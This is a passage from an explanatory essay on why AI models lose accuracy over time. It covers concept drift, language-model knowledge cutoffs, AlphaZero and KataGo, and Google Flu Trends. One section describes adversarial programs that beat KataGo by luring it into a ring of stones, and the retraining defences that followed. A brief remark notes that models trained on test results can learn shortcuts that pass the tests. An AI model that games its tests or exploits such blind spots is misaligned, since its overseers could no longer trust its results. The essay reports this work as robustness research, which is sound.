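where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. Plotting thousands of these values against dT shows the typical course of ageing for a pair, as well as how much individual deployments differ from it.

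Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs. In the gradual pattern, error grew linearly or more slowly, and sometimes fell again. In the explosive pattern, a model worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. A neural network trained on the weather data was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression on the same data stayed accurate for years. In a third pattern, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad deployments widened. Someone who looked only at the median would miss how much less predictable any single deployment had become.

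Some models' errors also rose and fell with the seasons, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the data showed no obvious seasonal cycle. Such a model would look accurate if tested exactly twelve months after training, but might be much less accurate at six months.

### Is ageing separate from drift?

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is distinct from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. Their main evidence is that two models can age very differently on the same data, as the neural network and the ridge regression did. They also argue that starting from random dates minimised the influence of long-term drift, and that many models degraded even though the data seemed stable.

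A frozen model's expected error changes only when the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. The weather example is consistent with this. The network and the regression make their largest errors on different kinds of days, so a shift toward days that the network predicts badly can raise its error without raising the regression's. Random starting dates do not remove drift, because every simulated deployment still compares two different periods.

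The apparent stability of the data is weak evidence too. The screening tested for abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. Flight delays could keep the same average and spread while their relationship to the airline or the time of day changed completely. A chart of delays would not show this kind of change, which is called concept drift.

How much accuracy a model loses in a shift depends on the model as well as the data, so an operator who watches only the data cannot tell which models are about to fail. Vela and colleagues add that settings, training set size and even the random seed can affect how a model's accuracy changes over time, much as the seed affected how well the ResNet-50 copies handled pixelated images.

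The 91% figure is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't specify how much error had to increase, or how soon, to count as degradation. The 128 pairs are also far from independent, since each dataset appears in four of them and 26 of the 32 datasets come from airports or stocks.

The relative error also compares a model with its own past, not with a newly trained model. A volatile year in the stock market would raise the error of almost any model, however recently it was trained. The squared error in dollars also quadruples if a share doubles in price and the model's predictions stay equally accurate in percentage terms.

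So the result does not mean that 91% of deployed models will fail, or that any particular kind will. Xiong and colleagues cite it to support the claim that most clinical AI models lose much of their effectiveness within years, but its only hospital data is about how long patients wait for an examination.

### Malware, where the opponent adapts

Malware writers, like spammers, adapt to the programs that try to catch them, so a detector that isn't retrained faces new malware designed to exploit its weak points. The classic study is *TESSERACT* (2019), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, which examined Android malware detectors. Published F1 scores had reached 0.99 out of a possible 1, but some experiments mixed old and new apps in both the training and the test data. A detector could then learn from malware newer than the samples it had to catch, which is impossible in real use. Scores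 fell sharply when the researchers trained on earlier apps and tested on later ones. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, also found that standard detectors get worse over time.

It is difficult to say how much of this decline malware authors cause. Android and legitimate apps also change, so a detector would probably lose some accuracy even if malware authors didn't try to evade it.

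### Language models and the news

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models get worse at their basic task, predicting the next word, when the text is newer than their training data. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on other documents from those two years. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

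The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the comparison model's on one collection of news, 16% higher on another and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. The gap widened over the two years. Part of the difference between the two news collections arises because the comparison model was more up to date on the second, where 35% of its training data came from the test period, compared with 6% on the first.

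The older model did worst on names and numbers, and it got worse faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Its perplexity was 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 overall. But it did much better on the second occurrence of such a word in a document if the first was still within its context window.

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model gives useful answers, so Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated more than 31,000 test questions from daily news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, the models' average accuracy fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58% to 52% on questions with four options. GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, was April 2023. It correctly answered 71% of the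 four-option questions about events in 2021, 56% for 2023 and 52% for 2024.

These models are now old, and the figures combine how well they remember events from before the cutoff with how well they forecast later ones. Declining to answer also counted as a mistake, which helped push two of the models below chance.

Even when Dai and colleagues gave the models the article containing the answer, most still became less accurate over the years. They attribute this to outdated internal representations of language. That may be right, but they had no model trained on current text for comparison, so the decline could instead have come from later articles or questions being harder.

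In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models for the earnings per share of 50 US companies, first from memory and then as a forecast based on the companies' earlier accounts. They compared earnings published before and after each model's financial knowledge ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol's success at recall fell from 87% to 31%, and its forecasting errors more than doubled. The forecasting errors of Qwen2.5-72B, a much older model, grew by about as much on the same questions. The later quarters were harder for both models to forecast, so there is no sign that Sol had become worse at forecasting.

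### How the questions shape the result

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the fall in a model's scores after its training cutoff depends heavily on how researchers write the questions. Many researchers have read this fall as a sign that the model had memorised the earlier questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a language model turn theorems from recent mathematics and physics papers into problems that take more than five steps to solve. Eight models answered 1,643 such problems and, on average, did about two percentage points better on papers published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones.

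The team also blanked out important words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three models to fill them in. This time all three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Three older models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points on a similar set. In a further test, the team used a language model to rewrite problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark on which scores clearly fall after the cutoff, and the fall disappeared.

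A likely explanation is that having seen the abstract helps a model fill in a blank, while the longer problems depend mostly on reasoning. Steady accuracy on the longer problems is therefore good evidence that the skill has not declined, but it does not show that the model knows anything about recent papers.

Scores can also drift for reasons unrelated to the training cutoff. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on questions grouped by year. Its scores fell on newer scientific papers, where it had to predict citations, but rose on newer news stories. An average over all years would hide both trends. The papers ended in 2025 and the news in 2020, before the stated February 2026 cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither trend can come from material that postdates its training.

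### Why knowledge runs out before the stated cutoff

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date for each model. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. But a model's knowledge rarely ends abruptly at its cutoff. Li and colleagues tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores began to fall on facts from October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff of June 2026, and were lowest on facts from that month.

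Four older models, whose training ended before most of the facts became public, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The newer models' scores fell by more than the older models' did, so harder questions alone do not explain the drop.

One reason for the early decline is that people go on writing about an event for years, so a model trained soon afterwards has seen only the first few accounts. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested this with software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that developers revise. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every library version in the benchmark, but they still did worse on newer versions of the functions that had changed. Their scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. The paper attributes this to there being less code that used the newer versions when the models were trained.

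Web crawls are another cause, because even a recent crawl contains much old text, including outdated copies of pages. Dai and colleagues suggest that text up to September 2021 may also be overrepresented in training data, partly because more websites began blocking crawlers after ChatGPT appeared.

Training can also take place in stages with different end dates. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,713 news events and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its stated cutoff was January 2025, close to the second drop but almost two years after the first. The researchers suggest that the model had one main round of training and then a more selective update. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer more often as the events became more recent, so the scores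 may understate what it had learned in training.

Some developers give separate dates for the end of a model's training data and the end of its reliable knowledge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives July 2025 and February 2025, respectively. Li and colleagues also estimated February 2025, although resampling their questions moved the estimate by several months. Asking a model for its cutoff is less dependable. Grok-4, for example, gave a date about a year earlier than the one Pęzik and colleagues measured.

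Measured cutoffs also depend on how "cutoff" is defined. Li and colleagues use the month in which scores reach their lowest level, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was June 2026, four months after the stated cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses the last quarter in which accuracy stays more than halfway from chance to the model's earlier level. For a model whose knowledge fades gradually, the second definition can give a date several months earlier.

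### Which tasks age fastest

On some tasks, models hardly lose accuracy over time. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), language models ranked possible targets for new drugs without looking anything up. Their AUC was 0.007 lower for trials that began after their training cutoffs, well within the margin of error. Some of those trials may have been announced before the cutoff, but excluding trials from the first year after the cutoff made no significant difference. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no visible decline on newer editions of two exams for doctors and dentists.

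The age of a text's content matters more than when it was written. Zhu, Chen and colleagues found in *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) that language models became worse over time at predicting BBC news but not at predicting new Wikipedia text. A model they used to classify samples of each classified 92% of the BBC texts as being about recent matters and 98% of the Wikipedia texts as being about history.

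| Task | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling company earnings (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Before and after its knowledge ran out, adjusted for an older model's scores | −47 points |
| Predicting a politician's party from a tweet | Per year of mismatch | −7.7 points |
| Identifying the publisher of a news article | Per year of mismatch | −5.5 points |
| Predicting suicide attempts (all years pooled) | Two-year-old model against a new one | −5% of its advantage over guessing |
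| Predicting the next word of news text | Up to two years after training, against a more current model | 6–16% higher perplexity |
| Telling people, places and organisations apart in tweets | Per year of mismatch | −1.0 point |
| Predicting the star rating of a review | Per year of mismatch | −0.3 points |
| Ranking drug targets | Before and after the cutoff | −0.007 AUC, within the margin of error |
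| Solving problems based on new mathematics and physics papers | Before and after the cutoff | +2.2 points |

The rows use different units, so their order is only a rough guide. But the two tasks that use tweets share a scale, and in the experiments of Luu and colleagues, models that predict a politician's party degraded eight times as fast as models that find names of people and cities. Knowing that a model works with social media posts therefore isn't enough to predict how long it will last. Politicians argue about different things from one year to the next, which probably changes the cues that reveal their party. The cues that mark a word as a name change much more slowly.

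## Board games, where the rules stay fixed

Models that guess a politician's party from a tweet lose almost eight points a year, while a frozen chess program loses nothing, because a good move in a given position stays good as long as the rules stay the same. Board games are therefore useful for studying what keeps a learned skill from degrading. The protection is narrower than the fame of these programs suggests, since the same kind of program can fail completely when someone moves a single blocked square or plays in a way it rarely encountered in training.

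### What a board game gives a learner

Chess, Go and similar games combine four properties that seldom occur together elsewhere:

1. The rules are fixed and the program has all of them, so it can compute exactly which position follows from any move.
2. Both players can see the whole position.
3. The score is exact and available the moment the game ends.
4. A computer can play as many new games as its owner will pay for, and these are the same kind of game that it will later play against opponents.

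A computer can produce real games of chess by simulating them, but hospital models that predict suicide attempts have no equivalent source of data. Their developers have to wait a year to learn whether a prediction was right, and the records leave out much of what matters. They could simulate patients, but simulated patients differ from real ones in ways that nobody fully knows.

Game programs used the first two properties long before they used machine learning. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes a design that dates from the earliest days of computer chess. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. In Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer chess championship, people chose what the evaluation function took into account, such as pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learns its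 evaluation function instead.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with random weights and trains entirely by self-play, which means that it plays against itself. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, a neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs,

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where θ stands for the network's weights. The list p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps.

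1. Search. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has rarely tried. How often it visited each move gives a second list of probabilities, π. Looking ahead corrects some of the network's mistakes, so π is usually better than p.
2. Self-play. The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
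3. Update. Using positions from these games, the training procedure adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the weights small.

If the network's estimate makes a player a slight favourite, with v = 0.2, and the player loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. If there are only two legal moves, and the network gave each 50% while the search gave them 90% and 10%, the second term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.33 if the network also gave 90% and 10%. After the update, the next search starts from better estimates, so it can find better moves, which the network then learns.

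The loop depends on all four properties. The search uses the rules to work out each position it looks at, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero. No human has to judge the result z. Because the program makes its own training data, it could generate 44 million games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

A complete view of a chess position includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. The best move can differ between two boards with the same pieces on the same squares, because a player has lost the right to castle in one of them, or because one more repetition would end the game in a draw. AlphaZero's inputs therefore include castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. Without these inputs, AlphaZero would face the kind of hidden context that Widmer and Kubat blamed for concept drift. Chess has only a few such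 circumstances, and the rulebook covers all of them.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* reports that in the final evaluation the system won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest.

### Why such a program does not age

The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. This fixes P(Y|X), where X is the position and Y is that result, so concept drift can't occur unless the rules change. A network frozen in 2017 therefore evaluates any given position as accurately today as it did then.

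Even under fixed rules, the frequency of each position, P(X), depends on who is playing. Silver and colleagues partly tested the effect of changing P(X) by starting matches from the 12 openings most popular with human players, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one. But AlphaZero had discovered these openings itself and played them often in training, so they did not take it far from familiar positions.

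A program whose play does not degrade over time can still make mistakes, and it will keep making them if it is never changed. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts a test of two leading programs for Awari, a traditional game in which players move seeds around a board. People had assumed both were almost perfect, but when researchers checked them against a database of perfect play, the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

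This is why the developers of game programs keep training them. KataGo is a strong open-source program for Go, a game in which players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Its current public training run began in November 2020 and has produced 95 million training games, according to KataGo's website, with stronger networks still appearing in 2026. The rules of Go have not changed, so the extra training removes mistakes that were there from the start. An old KataGo network now loses more often to the best programs than it once did, but only because they have improved. Its lower win rate against current opponents could be mistaken for ageing, even though the quality of its moves in a fixed set of positions has not changed.

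### One blocked square

A program benefits from the stability of a game's rules only while it is playing that game. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) tested what happens after a very small change. Two players take turns on a 7 × 7 grid with one square blocked by a brick, and whoever first gets four in a row wins. If the grid fills up without four in a row, the second player wins. The first player can always force a win, wherever the brick is, so a program that plays first and loses must have made a mistake.

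Tan and Motani trained their own version of AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick always on the central square, D4. They tested it against a minimax program that looks two moves ahead, assuming each side will choose its best move, and scores the resulting positions with a handwritten formula. AlphaZero played first and won 100–0. It won 100–0 even with its search switched off, playing the move its network rated highest.

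They then moved the brick one step diagonally, to E5, and AlphaZero lost 0–100. Searching ten times as much did not change the result. The minimax program, playing first against AlphaZero, won every game with the brick in either place. The paper gives a winning sequence for the central brick that also works with the brick at E5, so the change did not require a new strategy.

The score of 0–100 is weaker evidence than it appears, because both programs choose moves with little randomness in such a test and the hundred games may have been nearly identical. A more informative second test covered all 49 possible squares for the brick, with ten games on each. Tan and Motani also trained versions with the brick on two or three different squares, and gave every version either 100 or 1,000 steps of search per move.

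| Squares used for the brick in training | Wins with 100 search steps | Wins with 1,000 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| D3 and D4 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3 and D4 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

This is an extreme case of covariate shift. The brick's location is one of the network's inputs, and the right move for any given board has not changed. But that input never varied during training, so training never required the network to learn what a brick does. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had the same problem, because the coin had always been at the far right during their training.

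More search helps because the search applies the rules to the actual board, including the brick. However, it still mainly explores moves that the network rates highly, so it can miss the winning line if those ratings are bad enough. Varied training also required less computation during play than extra search did. The version trained on three squares won 90% of its games with 100 search steps, which took the basic program about six seconds a move. The version with ten times the search took 55 seconds a move and won 74%.

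Some of the improvement may come from familiarity. The training procedure adds mirror images of each game, and a brick at E5 is a mirror image of a brick at C3, so the version with three training squares had probably already seen E5. The version with two also won 100–0 there, without having seen it. Each row of the table also comes from a single trained program, so a different random seed might have given noticeably different percentages.

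### New rules for chess

If the rules of a game change, the right moves change with them. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) includes a chess variant in which pawns can advance only one square at a time. In one position from this variant, Black moves a knight to the edge of the board. In ordinary chess this looks like a blunder, because a white pawn could advance two squares and attack both of Black's knights. Under the new rule the pawn cannot get there in one move, so the knight is safe. The same move in the same position is bad in one game and good in the other, which is an example of concept drift.

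The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried nine rule changes. In one variant nobody may castle, in another stalemate counts as a win, and in a third players may capture their own pieces. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each variant, with the same settings, to find out what good play would look like and how often White would win.

This work is therefore not evidence that AlphaZero adapts to new rules. The researchers did not test the network trained on ordinary chess on any of the variants, so the results do not show how badly it would have played. They do show that a program can learn again quickly when the new rules are known. Once a rule is in the simulator, the program can generate correctly scored games under it, and Tomašev and colleagues could simulate the equivalent of decades of human play in a day. Measuring the strength of the new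 programs was harder, since these variants had no established players to compare them with. The team assumed that the programs were about equally strong and relied on Kramnik to judge their play.

Developers can also train one network in advance for many versions of a game. A single KataGo network handles a range of board sizes and rules, but the release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) state that KataGo's default networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25 × 25. Boards of that size need a network trained further on them. However, a network trained further only on 9 × 9 boards can no longer evaluate other sizes accurately, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*.

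### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Even with the usual rules and board, a program plays some positions much better than others. In self-play, it trains on the positions that its own moves lead to. KataGo's developer explained in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that this makes a program very good at ordinary games. But all the modern programs failed on one famous Go problem, so the developer trained KataGo on that problem alone for a week, using 28 graphics processors.

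An opponent can look for such gaps deliberately. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the weights. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above human level. They still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

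The attackers played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat them. Their most effective method was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then capture the whole ring before KataGo defended it. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo beats professionals but loses to an attacking program that amateurs beat. A program can be far stronger than any human on average and still handle one type of position worse than a beginner. The attacker made such positions come up more often, just as a spammer sends more of whatever a filter lets through. The rules and the right moves stayed the same.

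KataGo's developers responded by retraining the program. From December 2022, they started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the dangerous rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained new attackers, which often beat it.

| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
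|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the defence | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The fall from 65% to 56% is not evidence of progress, because the two figures come from different amounts of search. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker that had won 65% won only 27% when the search was 65,536 positions per move. With the same amount of search, the later attacker won 56% against the later network. This doesn't show that the defence got worse, because the attackers were different too. Both retrained networks were harder to beat than the network from 2022, but neither was safe from a new attacker.

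Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds in which KataGo trained against an attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, won 81% when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks again relied on rings, with differences in shape that a human player would hardly notice.

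The convolutional network was one possible cause, since all the vulnerable programs used one. The team therefore built a Go program on a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it lost to the same attack. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct errors in how it judges whether a group of stones is in danger. They have not shown this directly.

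### KataGo in 2026

Since these experiments, KataGo's developers have released their own transformer networks, in 2026. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that they provide stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, but the attacks of 2023 and 2024 succeeded against programs that were already superhuman at it. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was also vulnerable, so the new design alone is unlikely to have solved the problem.

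In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the deciding game as calm and territorial, with no sign of the ring attack. The handicap was so large that an AI evaluation gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the third game began. Such estimates do not account for human error. Shin's estimated chance had also passed 99% in the first game, which Shin lost. Before the match, Shin said that winning an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

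The result still surprised many people, since some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones. Shin had studied KataGo for months and remarked that it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may partly explain this. KataGo's search normally predicts an opponent's replies with KataGo's own network, so it rates a gamble that would work only against a weaker player as worthless.

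### Which other tasks are this stable

Of the four properties, only the fixed rules keep a program from going out of date. The others explain why the program gets so strong and why it can relearn so easily after a change. If a publisher altered the rules of a game every month, a frozen program would go out of date every month, but its developers could train a replacement as soon as they had the new rules. A complete view of the position helps but is not essential. Poker players hide their cards, and Plaat still counts poker among the games in which self-play has brought breakthroughs. None of the four properties guarantees that training will cover every kind of position, and KataGo, which has all four, still lost to opponents that an amateur could beat.

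Mathematics with proof checking comes closest to a board game. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. A valid proof stays valid, the problem is fully stated, and the checker gives a definite verdict without a human referee. An AI system can attempt as many proofs as its developers' computing budget allows. But somebody has to supply statements worth proving, and the checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The stability of mathematical rules is consistent with the steady scores of language models on newly published mathematics and physics in *Test of Time*.

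Automatic tests score a program quickly and allow unlimited attempts, but the score is less exact than checkmate. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so code can pass them all and still be wrong, and a model that trains on test results can learn shortcuts that pass the tests. The rules also change whenever developers revise the libraries the code relies on, and the language models in *LibEvoBench* did worse on the revised functions. If a team keeps every library at a fixed version, its programming is much closer to a board game until it upgrades.

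## Politics and economics, where the relationships change

A programming team can keep using the same version of its libraries, but no government can keep an economy or an electorate from changing. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has based a rule of thumb about where AI works on this difference. Two well-known failures, at Google and at the property company Zillow, seem to support the rule, but results from 2026 fit it less well.

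### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, as quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, holds that complex algorithms such as deep neural networks beat people when a situation is stable and well defined, as in chess and Go. When a situation is unstable, as with the spread of a virus, Gigerenzer advises avoiding these algorithms and relying only on one or two important cues. An interview published by the AI company Fractal contains a stronger claim, that there is no evidence that deep learning does better than simple human rules under uncertainty.

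The principle rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. *Heuristics* (Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015) defines risk as a situation in which people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, and uncertainty as one in which they don't. Someone betting on red at a European roulette wheel faces risk, because 18 of the 37 pockets are red. Someone founding a company faces uncertainty, because nobody can list everything that might happen to it, let alone assign each event a probability.

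In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave playing chess and planning a picnic as examples of decisions that lie beyond the ordinary theory of rational choice. Chess has roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, far too many for anyone to work through, but its rules define them all, so faster computers help a great deal. They help much less with planning a picnic, because no set of rules defines what can go wrong.

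Why would a simple rule ever beat a complex model? The usual explanation splits a model's expected squared error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the predictions would be off on average if developers trained the model repeatedly on different samples. Variance is how much the predictions would differ from one sample to the next. A rule such as "next week will be like this week" has no weights to fit, so a different training sample would not change it, though its bias may be large. A model with thousands of weights can have very little bias, but if it has only a few relevant cases to learn from, its variance can add more error than the lower bias removes.

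This argument is as much about the amount of relevant data as about stability. It allows that a complex model could do well in an unstable field if it keeps getting enough fresh data.

### Few cases, no replays

Relevant data are scarce in politics. The United States has held 60 presidential elections, 20 of them since 1948. Splitting the results by state makes the dataset look bigger than it is, because the polls tend to be wrong in the same direction in many states at once. If the errors in n states all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average carries only as much information as

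n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Nobody can rerun an election with a different candidate to get more data, whereas AlphaZero's developers could have it play another million games. Economists do build simulations of economies, but these rely on assumptions about how people behave, and those assumptions are usually what is in dispute.

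Some events also have no counterpart in the training data. US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to nearly 15% in April, when much of the country had closed because of COVID-19. The preceding seventy years of data contained no similar month from which a model could have learned.

People act on forecasts, which can change the outcome. If depositors believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. Investors also act on forecasts every day. Toby Shevlane, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already use the company's AI forecasts in trading decisions. If enough traders buy on the same forecast, the price rises immediately, and the pattern behind the forecast stops being profitable.

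### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation found in past data may stop holding as soon as a government bases a policy on it, because the relation depended on how people behaved under the old policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that firms and workers agree wages a year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour turns out cheaper than planned and firms hire more people. In a simplified economy, with u for the unemployment rate, π for inflation and πᵉ for expected inflation, all in per cent,

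u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

For twenty years the central bank keeps inflation at about 2%, with some random variation, so everyone expects 2%. Putting πᵉ = 2 into the equation gives

u = 6 − 0.5π

An analyst who fits a line to those twenty years will find exactly this relation, and it will pass any test on held-out years. It appears to show that accepting 6% inflation would bring 3% unemployment.

The government accepts the trade and raises inflation to 6%. In the first year unemployment falls to 3%, because people still expect 2% inflation and u = 5 − 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 3. Then workers start to expect 6% and ask for higher wages, so the surprise disappears and unemployment returns to 5%, although the fitted line still gives 3%. To get back to 3%, the government would need 10% inflation, and that would work only until people came to expect 10%.

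For a model whose only input is inflation, this is concept drift, because the same inflation rate now goes with a different unemployment rate. With expected inflation as a second input, the relation did not change. The missing input is like the missing region in Widmer and Kubat's "mild weather" example. But adding expected inflation to the old data would not have helped the analyst, because it had stayed at 2% for the whole period. Tan and Motani's game program had the same problem with a brick that never moved in training.

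In 1975 the United States had both high inflation, at about 9%, and high unemployment, at about 8.5%, which the older reading of the trade-off did not account for. Oil prices had quadrupled shortly before, so this isn't a clean test. The critique applies only when policy changes, so a forecaster in the example could have kept using the fitted line as long as the central bank didn't change how it set policy. The economist Christopher Sims argued that most policy decisions stay within a pattern that people already expect.

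### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using search queries to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. It hoped to be faster than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose official figures arrived a week or two late.

As the article *Social media* describes it, Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's record of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 that matched best. They then fitted a very small model:

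logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q)

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use the chosen queries, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The project's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with CDC data, which gave it a reputation for being 97% accurate. The correlation shows that the two series rose and fell together, but a model that always gave twice the true number would have a correlation of 1.

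Google's flu estimates were too low in spring 2009, when swine flu arrived outside the normal season, and Google revised the model that autumn. The estimates later became too high. In 2014, the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues found that Google had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point by about a factor of two. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

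Several things went wrong in this case, and only some of them were changes in the world, though people often cite it as an example of a model failing because the world changed.

One was the way the engineers chose the queries. With 50 million candidates and a few years of weekly data, many queries will match flu by chance or because they are also popular in winter. The engineers removed some obvious ones by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball. The remaining queries may still have worked partly as a sign of winter, a shortcut like the ink on the skin photographs. This fault was present before the shift, but it did no harm until flu came in spring.

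News coverage of flu is a better example of concept drift. When flu is in the headlines, healthy people search for it too, so the same number of searches indicates fewer cases. If β₁ is 1 and worried readers double the odds that a search concerns flu, an estimate of 3% rises to 5.8% even if nobody else falls ill. Lazer and colleagues also suspected a change by Google's engineers, who had begun suggesting health-related search terms to users. These suggestions would change what people typed.

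*Social media* also mentions that the model could not tell flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. That weakness was there on the first day.

Finally, Google left the model alone for long periods. A reanalysis in *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) estimated when a refit would have been worthwhile. It found that, across a wide range of attitudes to risk, Google should have refitted the model sometime between 2008 and 2009, and definitely before 2011. The paper concludes that loss of accuracy over time played a major role in the failure. A refit would not have solved everything, because data from 2010 could not have shown how heavily newspapers would cover flu in the winter of 2012–13.

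#### Predicting with one data point

Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, reports that a far simpler algorithm predicted flu substantially better than Google had. The simpler algorithm forecasts that the share of doctor visits for flu will equal the latest official figure.

A hypothetical example shows how such a crude rule can beat a model. Suppose the true share over six weeks is 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3%, and last week's figure is always available. From the second week on, the rule is wrong by one percentage point each week, while a model that reads 50% too high is wrong by 1.9 points on average. The rule's errors don't build up because each new figure corrects it, but the model is never corrected.

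If the model read only 10% too high, its average error would be 0.38 points and it would easily beat the simple rule. The rule's win therefore reflects how badly calibrated Google's model had become, and is little evidence about whether search data are useful. The rule also received a new CDC figure every week, while Google's model used only search data for most of the time it ran. Lazer and colleagues found that combining search data with slightly old CDC data worked better than using either alone. A large part of the rule's win may therefore be due to fresh data rather than simplicity.

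The rule also cannot provide the early warning for which Google built its system. Its estimates always lag, so they are too low while an epidemic grows and too high while it fades.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

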